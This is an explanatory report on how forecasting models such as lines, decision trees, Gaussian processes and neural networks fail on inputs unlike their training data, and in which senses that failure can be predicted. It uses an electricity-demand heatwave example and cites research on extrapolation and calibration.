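# How forecasting models fail on inputs unlike their training data, and whether the failure can be predicted

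## What does it mean for a forecasting model to fail predictably?

A forecasting model is a rule that uses current information to predict an outcome nobody has observed yet. People fit the rule to past cases and then apply it to new ones, as weather services do to forecast tomorrow's rain and retailers do to forecast next month's sales. Some new cases resemble none of the past ones, but the model still produces a forecast for them. Researchers in statistics, meteorology, economics and machine learning study how wrong such forecasts tend to be and whether users can know anything about the error beforehand.

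Suppose a utility forecasts a city's peak electricity demand from the day's temperature. Its engineers fit a model to records from several summers, with daily temperatures between 20 °C and 35 °C. Peak demand rises from about 2,850 megawatts (MW) on the coolest days to 3,600 MW on the hottest, or roughly 50 MW per degree. Then the weather service predicts 45 °C, and the engineers enter that temperature into the model.

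These numbers are invented, but utilities have faced this situation. Portland, Oregon, reached 46 °C in June 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Ruthless Heat Wave Baking U.S. Northwest Triggers Blackouts*. At the public utility of Snohomish County, Washington, demand rose 20% above its previous peaks. The man who planned the utility's water releases said "we all saw loads outside of our modeling forecasts", according to HeraldNet's *How the PUD kept things humming during the record heat wave*.

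### New inputs and new relations

The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the cases the engineers used to fit the model. In this example, it includes many days in the high twenties, a few near 35 °C and none above that. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or unfamiliar input, is one that is very unlikely under this distribution or absent from it, such as 45 °C. Extrapolation is predicting for inputs beyond the region the data cover.

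Conditions can depart from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, summers grow hotter, but households respond to each temperature as they did before. Under regime change, the relation itself changes. For example, many households install air conditioning, and a 33 °C day that used to draw 3,500 MW now draws 3,700 MW. Machine-learning papers usually call this kind of change concept shift or concept drift. In the notation of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey of the field, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of outcomes given the input, P(Y|X), while concept shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

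Heatwaves tend to bring both unfamiliar temperatures and a new relation between temperature and electricity demand. During a heatwave in June 2026, Britain reached a record 37.7 °C and requests for home air conditioning more than quadrupled (Young, 2026, *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system*). The new relation is also hard to predict. *The impact of heatwave-driven air conditioning adoption on electricity demand* (2025), a simulation for Germany, put the peak at 12.9 gigawatts under one assumption about when people switch their units on and at 9.5 under another.

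The utility's records cannot be used to tell the two kinds of change apart at 45 °C. Nobody has observed the city at that temperature, so there is no old relation to compare with the new one.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Engineers usually check a model on held-out data. They set aside a random fifth of the days, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the days set aside. An average error of, say, 50 MW is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar days. But the held-out days came from the same summers as the training days, so none was hotter than 35 °C, and the average doesn't measure how the model behaves at 45 °C.

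Two models can therefore have the same test score and give very different forecasts for the hot day. A straight line assumes that the slope of 50 MW per degree persists, and gives 4,100 MW. An ensemble of decision trees, a common type of model, holds its last value constant outside the data, which amounts to assuming that the slope drops to zero, and gives 3,600 MW. The records give no reason to prefer either forecast. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) write in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the data alone do not determine the relation outside the observed inputs, and that extrapolation is "impossible without additional extrapolation assumptions".

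Such disagreements occur in models fitted to real demand. *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025) compares two ways of relating household consumption to temperature. In one, demand starts to fall once the temperature drops below −13.3 °C, a result the paper calls implausible. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) objects to ranking forecasting models by average held-out error because this leaves out the conditions under which each model fails. It cites the COVID-19 lockdowns, when well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size.

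### Probabilistic forecasts and how to score them

A point forecast is a single number, such as 3,550 MW for a day of 34 °C. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes. For example, a bell curve centred on 3,550 MW with a standard deviation of 60 MW puts 90% of the probability between about 3,450 and 3,650 MW.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a 20% chance of demand above 3,600 MW on each of 100 days, demand should exceed that level on about 20 of them. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. Over 200 days, 90% intervals should contain about 180 outcomes. If they contain 150, coverage is 75% and the intervals are too narrow.

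Both are averages, so they can barely change even when the model fails on the day that matters most. If the intervals contain 90% of outcomes on 999 ordinary days but miss the outcome on the single 45 °C day, overall coverage drops only from 90% to 89.9%.

A calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated a forecaster who ignores current conditions and issues the same long-run distribution every time. This forecaster did as well on the standard calibration check as an ideal forecaster with full knowledge of the current state, but its forecasts lacked sharpness, meaning they were not concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes. A utility that forecast the same wide distribution of demand for every summer day would have the same problem.

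Proper scoring rules assess both qualities at once. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, a scoring rule assigns a penalty from the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score, for yes-or-no events, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that demand will exceed 4,000 MW:

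- Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Stating 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, so exaggeration costs something.
- Under the plain difference |p − y|, which is not proper, stating 0.7 gives 0.42 and stating 1.0 gives 0.30, so exaggeration pays.

The logarithmic score, −log p, penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. If the forecaster gave the event a 1% chance and it happens, the penalty is 4.6 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. For quantities such as demand, meteorologists favour the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 4,100 MW scores 200 if the outcome is 4,300 MW. A forecast that puts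 half its probability on 4,000 MW and half on 4,400 MW scores 100 for the same outcome.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Every forecaster is imperfect far from its training data, so the choice of rule matters more there than it usually does.

Scoring models only on the days when demand broke records can make a worse model look better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. It compares a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first and 1.61 for the extremist, because selecting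 high outcomes favors anyone who always forecasts high. The utility can avoid this problem by grouping days by forecast temperature, which is available before demand is known.

### Noise and lack of data

Electricity demand on two 30 °C days can differ by 100 MW because a factory closed or a football match kept people at home. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more days of the same records will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough about the relation between temperature and demand. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, it should shrink as observations accumulate. The boundary between the two can move if the utility starts to record factory closures, because the model can then explain part of what had counted as noise.

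The utility has data from hundreds of days at 30 °C, so nearly all the uncertainty in its forecasts at that temperature comes from noise. It has no data at 45 °C, and this lack of data becomes the main source of uncertainty. A model that still uses its usual standard deviation of 60 MW at 45 °C accounts only for the noise.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is convenient, but it has critics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts. *Position* (2025) gives an example in which definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. A learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses, that an event is certain and that it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain.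 Anyone using a model's figure for "epistemic uncertainty" therefore has to ask which definition produced it.

Regime change fits the split even less well. The utility's model has no variable for the number of air conditioners in the city, and training it on more summers from before they were installed would not add one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a third category, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and the type of model are adequate.

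### Four senses of predictable failure

In this report, a forecasting model fails predictably when its user can know something about the failure in advance. The user may know a limit on the error, its direction, that a warning will come when the failure occurs, or how often the model fails and how large its errors are over many cases.

Limiting how wrong a forecast can be outside the observed range requires an assumption about what happens there. Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that the slope of the relation stays between the smallest and largest slopes found inside the range. Suppose that between 20 °C and 35 °C, each extra degree added between 20 and 80 MW of demand. If demand is 3,600 MW at 35 °C, it would then be between 3,800 and 4,400 MW at 45 °C. The straight line's forecast of 4,100 MW could be wrong by at most 300 MW, though the user cannot tell in which direction. If a rush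 to buy air conditioners pushes the slope above 80 MW per degree, this limit no longer holds.

It can be possible to predict the direction of a model's error without being able to limit its size. Under the weaker assumption that demand does not fall as the temperature rises, the tree ensemble, whose forecast stays at 3,600 MW, will never forecast too much for the hot day, but we cannot tell how far below actual demand its forecast may be.

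The engineers don't need a theory of demand to set up a warning. They can program an alarm for any temperature above 35 °C, or use a deviation score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. Here the score could be 10, the number of degrees above the hottest recorded day. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) stress in *TrustMix* that such a score gives no information about what to predict instead. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty estimate may not rise for inputs far from its training data, so users cannot assume it will serve as an alarm.

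Estimating how often a model fails, and how large its errors tend to be, requires many cases. Suppose a regulator pools records from dozens of utilities and finds 60 days hotter than any in the local model's training data, and the forecast missed by more than 10% on 12 of them. A utility can then estimate that the chance of such a miss on a day like these is about one in five and hold reserves accordingly, without knowing whether tomorrow's forecast will miss that badly.

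*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formalizes this last sense. A second model predicts whether the first will succeed on a given case, and a proper scoring rule grades those predictions. The first model's unpredictability is the lowest expected penalty that any predictor of an allowed complexity can reach. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5% but differ in how predictably they fail. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger can check the conditions and decide whether to travel. Simple predictors can find no pattern in the failures of two of the others.

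But the second model was also trained on past cases, so it can also fail on a day sufficiently unlike those cases.

A failure can be predictable in any of the four senses and still be large. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the extreme case: "a model that always fails is fully predictable". Suppose demand on the 45 °C day turns out to be 4,300 MW. The tree ensemble's forecast is 700 MW too low, and its user expected it to be too low. The line's forecast is only 200 MW too low, but its user did not know whether it would be too high or too low.

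### Graceful degradation, and what it might cost

Graceful degradation means that performance worsens gradually as inputs become less familiar, towards that of a known fallback. The fallback prediction is whatever answer the user has chosen for cases where the model's own prediction no longer deserves trust. Ziomek and colleagues build this behaviour by mixing two forecasts:

p(y|x) = T(x) · p_model(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y|x)

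The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards zero as the deviation score grows. Suppose the utility's fallback is the average summer day, 3,225 MW with a standard deviation of 250, and the weight at 45 °C is 0.2. Mixing the line's forecast of 4,100 MW, which has a standard deviation of 60, with this fallback gives a forecast of 3,400 MW with a standard deviation of about 420. For an outcome of 4,300 MW, the mixture misses by 900 MW and the line by 200. But the mixture is less overconfident, because its miss is a little over two of its stated standard deviations, while the line's is more than three.

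Graceful degradation thus means that performance declines gradually, and a model can degrade this way without any of the four kinds of advance knowledge. Its forecasts can slide towards a poor fallback with no useful limit on the error, no known direction, no warning to the user, and no record of how often this happens. A model can also give perfect warning without degrading gradually, for example if it makes no forecast above 35 °C and passes every such case to an engineer, which is called abstention.

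A model with these properties may be less accurate on familiar data. Suppose one model has an average error of 50 MW on ordinary days but no assurance about its error at 45 °C, while another has an average error of 60 MW on ordinary days and a credible error limit of 300 MW at 45 °C. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* holds that predictability should take priority over performance. A utility that experiences 45 °C once in fifty years might reasonably prefer the first model. How much accuracy on familiar data, if any, is worth giving up to know how a model will fail on unfamiliar data?

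## What do different kinds of model predict far from their data?

Suppose the true relation between an input x and an outcome y is y = x². An analyst who doesn't know this has about a hundred observations, with x spread evenly from 0 to 10. The outcomes lie between 0 and 100 and average 33. She fits four common kinds of model and uses each to forecast y at x = 15, where the true value is 225.

A straight line predicts 133 and a decision tree about 98. A Gaussian process, which forecasts from the outcomes at similar inputs, predicts about 33 under one common choice of settings. A simple neural network predicts about 200 if it continues the slope it learned near x = 10. Between 0 and 10, the tree, the Gaussian process and the network can all match the data closely, while the line typically misses by about 7.

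Now suppose that the outcome levels off at 100 once x passes 10, as a factory's output does when it reaches capacity. Or suppose that it falls back to 30. The observations between 0 and 10 are identical in all three cases, so the fitted models and their forecasts are identical too. Only the errors (forecast minus truth) change:

| Model | Forecast at x = 15 | Error if y = 225 | Error if y levels off at 100 | Error if y falls to 30 |
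|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 133 | −92 | +33 | +103 |
| Decision tree | 98 | −127 | −2 | +68 |
| Gaussian process | 33 | −192 | −67 | +3 |
| ReLU network | 200 | −25 | +100 | +170 |

The network has the smallest error in the first case and the largest in the other two.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on how well any test can tell two candidate processes apart using n noisy observations from inside the training range. In the less favourable of the two cases, the analyst's chance of naming the right process is at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where ε is the typical gap between the processes inside the range, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 1, the limit is 69%. But x² and its levelled-off version are identical below x =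 10, so ε is zero and the limit is 50%, however many observations she collects from that range.

### Lines and trees

The least-squares line through these data is y = 10x − 16.7. Its slope is an average over the whole range, so it is already too shallow at x = 10, where the true curve rises by 20 per unit, and the gap between the line and the curve widens as x increases further.

A decision tree splits the range of x into intervals, called leaves, and forecasts the average outcome of the training observations in each leaf. If the last split is at x = 9.8 and the observations above it average 98, the tree forecasts 98 for every input above 9.8, whether it is 9.9 or 15,000. Random forests average many trees and boosting methods add many small ones together, so their forecasts are also constant beyond the last split in any of the trees, like the utility's tree forecast above 35 °C. *Local Gaussian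 process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) avoids this by attaching a Gaussian process to an ensemble of trees, so forecasts far from the data depend on the Gaussian process's assumptions instead of staying constant.

### Why a Gaussian process returns to its starting assumption

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, the analyst chooses a mean m, which is her forecast in the absence of evidence, and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the outcomes at any two inputs. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

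k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The constant s is the spread she expects before seeing data. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the influence of an observation fades with distance, and *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) points out that it is the only feature of the covariance structure this kernel can learn from data. After the analyst adds her observations, the forecast at a new input x* is

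μ(x*) = m + k(x*, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m)

where X and y are the training inputs and outcomes, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term is the correction that the data make to the starting assumption. It multiplies every observation's contribution by a kernel value between x* and a training input. Far from the data all those kernel values are close to zero, so the correction disappears and only m is left. The variance of the forecast returns to s² for the same reason.

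This example uses a single noise-free observation, y = 100 at x = 10, with m = 33, s = 30 and ℓ = 1. At x = 11 the correlation with the observation is 0.61, and the forecast is 74 with a standard deviation of 24. At x = 12 the correlation is 0.14 and the forecast is 42. At x = 15 the correlation is about 0.000004, and the forecast is 33 with a standard deviation of 30. Using all hundred observations would improve the forecast just past x = 10 but make almost no difference at x = 15.

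*Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) gives an informal proof that this reversion happens with every regular stationary kernel, one that depends only on the distance between inputs. It contrasts these kernels with linear models, polynomials and neural networks, which tend not to revert. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a cosmology paper, states the same limit for the kernel above, where a forecast many length scales from the nearest observation is uncorrelated with the data and has the spread the analyst assumed at the start.

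This makes the failure unusually easy to anticipate, since the analyst chose the fallback, but the forecast can still be badly wrong. Even with a stated spread of 30, the true value of 225 is more than six standard deviations above the forecast of 33. Many analysts leave m at zero, in which case the forecast at x = 15 is zero. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a process to fifteen noisy points from a sloping wave, and beyond the data the forecast drops the slope and returns to zero. The paper's remedy is a nonzero mean function or a kernel with longer reach.

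Reversion can also occur in a gap between observations. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) fits curves of how much of a drug has dissolved over time, a quantity that cannot fall. With the observations at two neighbouring time points removed, the fitted curve dipped towards its prior mean of zero and was no longer monotonic.

With a longer length scale, forecasts return to the prior mean farther from the data. With ℓ = 10, the correlation between x = 10 and x = 15 is 0.88, so the data still have plenty of influence there, but the correlation between x = 10 and x = 50 is only 0.0003. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead estimates the mean and the kernel from a collection of earlier series of the same kind. Forecasts then revert to what those earlier series did, which is a better fallback only if the new series resembles them.

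### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger, so its graph has one bend. A network of such units with a single input is therefore a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends where the data curve and none beyond the data, so the last segment continues indefinitely. Suppose the data follow x² up to x = 10 and the last segment matches the true slope there, which is 20. The forecast at x = 15 is then 100 + 5 × 20 = 200, which is 25 too low. The shortfall is (x − 10)², so it grows to 400 at x = 30 and 8,100 at x = 100.

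Researchers had reported as early as 1992 that neural networks extrapolate simple polynomials badly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave a general explanation in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. It was already clear that the predictions of a network with finitely many straight segments must eventually follow a straight line, but in principle this could happen very far away. The paper proves that for a network with one hidden layer, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation every time (R² above 0.99). The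 networks therefore failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

The networks succeeded on linear targets, but only if the training data covered every direction. Xu and colleagues prove this as well, and in their experiments networks that saw only positive values of some inputs extrapolated a linear relation wrongly. This would matter for the electricity utility if all its hot days had also been humid. A network could fit those days perfectly and still get a hot, dry day wrong, even if demand were exactly linear in temperature and humidity.

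The shape of the unit matters too. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² on inputs from −3 to 3 with three types of network and followed the predictions outwards:

- With ReLU units, the forecast continued along roughly 6x − 9, the tangent to the curve at x = 3.
- With sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, the forecast levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A user who expected it to stay at the edge value of 9, as a tree would, would have been wrong.
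- GELU units are common in large language models and are flat on one side only, so one might expect a network of them to flatten on one side as well. It grew in both directions, because the fit used units facing both ways. At x = 200 it gave 1,100, where the truth is 40,000.

The same pattern of growth on both sides appeared in 14 of 15 trained GELU networks of different sizes, so knowing how one unit behaves is not enough to know how a network will extrapolate. Rocha and colleagues give the target |x|, which has a single bend, as a control. A ReLU network with data on both sides of the bend extrapolates |x| with essentially no error, because its last segments happen to continue along the target.

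### Classifiers that become more certain

A classifier gives a probability to each of several categories. Two years before Xu and colleagues' paper, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* how straight-line continuation affects those probabilities.

Suppose the analyst only wants to know whether y exceeds 50. Her network computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. With two categories, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the "yes" score minus the "no" score. Far from the data, both scores are straight lines, so d grows without limit in size unless their slopes are equal. If d = 0.4(x − 7), the probability of "yes" is 77% at x = 10, 96% at x = 15 and 99.99% at x = 30. The last two figures are for a region where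 she has no observations. If y falls back to 30 and stays there, the forecast at x = 30 gets a logarithmic score of 9.2 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

Hein and colleagues prove that scaling up almost any input far enough brings the network's confidence in some category arbitrarily close to 100%. The result holds as long as no two categories have identical slopes in the outer regions, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common repair, only slows the rise in confidence. Another common repair, rejecting low-confidence cases, misses these inputs because the confidence is high.

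A radial basis function (RBF) network is a classifier that becomes uncertain far from its training data. It builds each category's score from bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from those points, all the bumps fade to zero, so the scores become equal and each of K categories gets a probability of about 1/K. A Gaussian process returns to its mean for the same reason, because the influence of the training points fades with distance.

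The theorem about ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly cover image classifiers. It is more relevant to economic and epidemic forecasting, where many inputs, such as prices and case counts, have no fixed upper limit. However, it does not give the rate at which confidence rises in any particular network.

### What one normalisation layer changes

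Layer normalisation is an optional step in a network that subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do 10, 20 and 60. An input that makes every value in the layer ten times larger therefore has the same effect on the following layers as the original input.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove how this affects forecasts far from the data. They start from a known result. If gradient descent trains a network with infinitely wide layers to convergence, the network's prediction, averaged over the random starting weights, equals the forecast of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. The formula in the section on Gaussian processes then applies with m = 0 and no noise, so forecasts far from the data depend on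 how this kernel behaves as x* moves away.

For fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalisation, the kernel grows with the size of the input. Ziomek and colleagues show that, for some finite training sets, the expected prediction then grows without limit. They do not show this for every training set, because the growing contributions of different observations can cancel. With at least one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the kernel's value for any input paired with itself stays below a constant. For any finite training set, the expected prediction then stays within a finite bound, however distant the input.

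That limit rises with the number of training points, the size of the largest outcome and the constant that caps the kernel. It also rises as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix approaches zero, which happens when some training inputs are nearly duplicates under the kernel. Because the proof covers the worst possible data, the limit may be very loose. Suppose there are 100 observations with outcomes between −100 and 100, a kernel cap of 1 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01. An argument of the same type then guarantees only that the expected forecast stays between −10,000 and 10,000. An engineer could use such a guarantee to rule out an infinite voltage, but it would not help a utility decide how much power to buy.

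Real networks also have finite width, and the theorem concerns an average over starting weights, whereas a user has one trained network. The paper shows that, even with layer normalisation, no single limit covers all the many settings of the weights that can fit the same data equally well. The theorem's result therefore depends on gradient descent finding a particular kind of solution.

The experiments are therefore important, and they used ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic curve, the network without normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data, and those with it soon levelled off. Their tests on real data asked whether levelling off improves accuracy:

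- The first used 45,730 proteins. The networks learned to predict a measure of structural similarity from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then made predictions for larger ones. On the small proteins all methods had an R² of about 0.6. On the large ones it was 0.50 with layer normalisation, wherever the layer stood, 0.31 without it, and 0.27 for XGBoost, a popular method based on trees.
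- The second estimated people's ages from photographs. The training set contained faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test used faces labelled "Others". The best network, with normalisation before its first hidden layer, scored 0.68 on familiar groups and 0.47 on the new one. All versions did about equally well on familiar groups, and the one without normalisation did worst on the new group.

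The protein results suggest that bounded output isn't the whole explanation, because XGBoost, a tree ensemble, also gives bounded forecasts and did no better than the unnormalised network. Whether the forecasts level off at a sensible value probably matters more than whether they level off at all. On a target that keeps growing, such as x², levelling off should make the forecasts worse. The paper acknowledges that some users will want a linear trend to continue, and doesn't claim that layer normalisation solves extrapolation.

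Neither behaviour is universal. Rocha and colleagues limit their account of diverging forecasts to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, because the predictions of networks with many inputs often drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) instead. The OCS is the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss if the input is ignored.

### What has to be true of the target

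The simplest way to extrapolate well is to know the form of the relation. If the analyst suspects a square law and gives her network x² instead of x, the relation becomes linear and a ReLU network can extrapolate it correctly. Xu and colleagues propose that some networks for graph problems, such as finding the shortest route, likewise work on much larger graphs than they were trained on because their designers built the necessary non-linear step, such as taking a minimum, into the network.

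Aguilar and colleagues tested the idea on planets outside the solar system. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and is linear in the logarithms of all three. They fitted models to 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. A linear regression on logarithms had an average error of 3.8% on the distant planets, and its estimated exponents for distance and mass, 1.493 and −0.493, were close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network on the raw inputs had an error of 6.9% on nearby planets and 79% on distant ones. Giving the network logarithms reduced the error on distant planets only to 61%, so accurate extrapolation required a linear model as well as logarithmic inputs.

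Assuming the wrong functional form can produce much larger errors than assuming none. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curve x² is hard to distinguish from an exponential curve with the same endpoints, but at x = 10, x² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. The same researchers fitted models to noisy data from x² between 1 and 2, then tested them between 2 and 10. A regression that assumed a power law had an average error of 3.2%, while one that assumed exponential growth had an error above 9,999%. A neural network that assumed neither had an error of 85%. TabPFN, a network pretrained on many small tables of data, also had an error of 85%, even with the correct logarithms, because its forecasts stayed within the range of outcomes in the training data, as a decision tree's do.

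The regressions' errors inside the training range were 1.0% and 3.2%, so the data did favour the power law a little. Aguilar and colleagues suggest strengthening this kind of evidence by holding out the observations nearest the edge of the data instead of a random selection. In 300 trials with a sine curve, this method picked the correct form every time, while cross-validation, which holds out random portions in turn, picked it in 81%. The method works only if the rival forms start to diverge before the data run out, so it would not detect an outcome that levels off at exactly x = 10.

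Some recent theory assumes something weaker than a known formula. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) assumes that the target is holomorphic, which is an extreme form of smoothness. A power series reproduces such a function around every point of a region, so its values on a short interval determine its values throughout the region. The curve x² meets this assumption, but the version that levels off has a kink at x = 10, so the assumption rules it out before anyone looks at the data.

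Even then, small errors inside the range can become large ones outside it. For a polynomial of degree n in one input, their paper gives an upper limit of n·ζⁿ on this amplification. Here ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1), and ω is the forecast point's distance from the center of the training range when that range is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the example, x = 15 gives ω = 2 and ζ = 3.73. A typical error of 1 inside the range could therefore grow to as much as 28 at x = 15 for a quadratic, about 3,600 for degree 5, and more than 5 million for degree 10. A low degree can keep the amplification small, but the forecast then improves much more slowly with more data.

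With many inputs the trade-off can be milder. Adcock and colleagues prove that if the outcome depends more and more smoothly on successive inputs, the error over a somewhat wider range can shrink at the same rate as the error inside the training range. How wide that range can be depends on how smooth the outcome is. They also trained ordinary networks on a standard six-input model of an electrical circuit. Ten times as much training data cut the error inside the training range by a factor of about 2.5, and the error over a range 1.3 times as wide by a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, with polynomials in 32 inputs, the theory guaranteed improvement only for ranges up to 1.34 times as wide as the training range, but the error kept falling even over a range 1.8 times as wide.

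These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in *Exactness at Inference*, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it reproduces the structure of the process that generated the data. The circuit networks were fitted approximations, yet their errors outside the range still fell with more data. A weaker version of the claim could still hold, since Adcock and colleagues guarantee nothing beyond a limited region. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) covers arbitrarily large graphs, but only with suitable regularisation, carefully chosen training examples, features confined to a compact set, and a class of models whose parameters control how steeply the output can change.

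A forecaster would have trouble using the theorems in *Into the Danger Zone* directly. They apply to specially constructed models, some of them impractical to compute, and the builder must know in advance how far the new inputs will reach. The ordinary networks in the experiments did well without that knowledge, but nobody has proved why. The theory also doesn't cover extrapolation in time, where a model continues a series past its last observation.

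## Do deep networks fall back on an average answer?

Most of the networks in the previous section had only a few inputs. An image classifier has thousands, because every pixel is an input, and its predictions may follow a different pattern far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictions of such networks tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. That constant was often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single prediction for a model that ignores its input. If this happened reliably, anyone with the training data could estimate what a network would predict for an input unlike any it had seen.

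### Calculating the OCS

For N training outcomes y₁, …, y_N, the formula is:

f_OCS = arg min_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The inputs do not appear in the formula, but the choice of loss matters. Take the electricity utility again, whose summer days had an average peak demand of 3,225 MW with a standard deviation of 250:

- With squared error, the OCS is the average outcome, 3,225 MW.
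- With a Gaussian likelihood loss, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The OCS is then the mean and standard deviation of all the training outcomes, 3,225 and 250.
- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the OCS is the frequency of each category. If demand exceeded 3,500 MW on 15% of the training days, the OCS for "will demand exceed 3,500 MW?" is 15%.

Kang and colleagues suggest reading the OCS as the most cautious prediction available, but it is cautious only if the new outcomes resemble the old ones. If demand reaches 4,300 MW on the 45 °C day, a forecast of 3,225 MW with a standard deviation of 250 MW is too low by 1,075 MW, or more than four standard deviations. The user would at least know the direction of the error, since a forecast that reverts to the average is too low for any record high.

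### The test on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven sets of images and one set of Amazon reviews, then tested each network on data that differed from its training set. For example, they gave sketches to a network trained on photographs of the same kinds of object, and blurred faces to a network that had learned to estimate age from sharp ones. The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The review model was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Together, the tests covered the three losses above.

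To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a second, simpler classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. Their OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means it cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The average distance between the network's predictions and the OCS shrank as the score rose, fairly consistently across the losses, architectures and types of shift.

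Shrinking outputs could explain part of this result, because a classifier whose scores all shrink towards zero will look less certain whatever the OCS is. But they would not by themselves explain why networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted larger variances as the shift increased.

The evidence for text and transformers is weaker than the evidence for images because it comes only from the review dataset. Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident about cases they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the OCS.

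The OOD score also measures how easy it is to tell two datasets apart, which doesn't always match how hard the new one is to predict. If the utility tested its model only on humid days from its own records, a classifier could easily pick them out and the score would be high, even though the model had seen many such days. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their distance measure is informative only if the datasets have about the same mix of outcomes. The heatwave doesn't meet that condition, because demand itself moves outside its old range.

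### How unfamiliar inputs lose their influence

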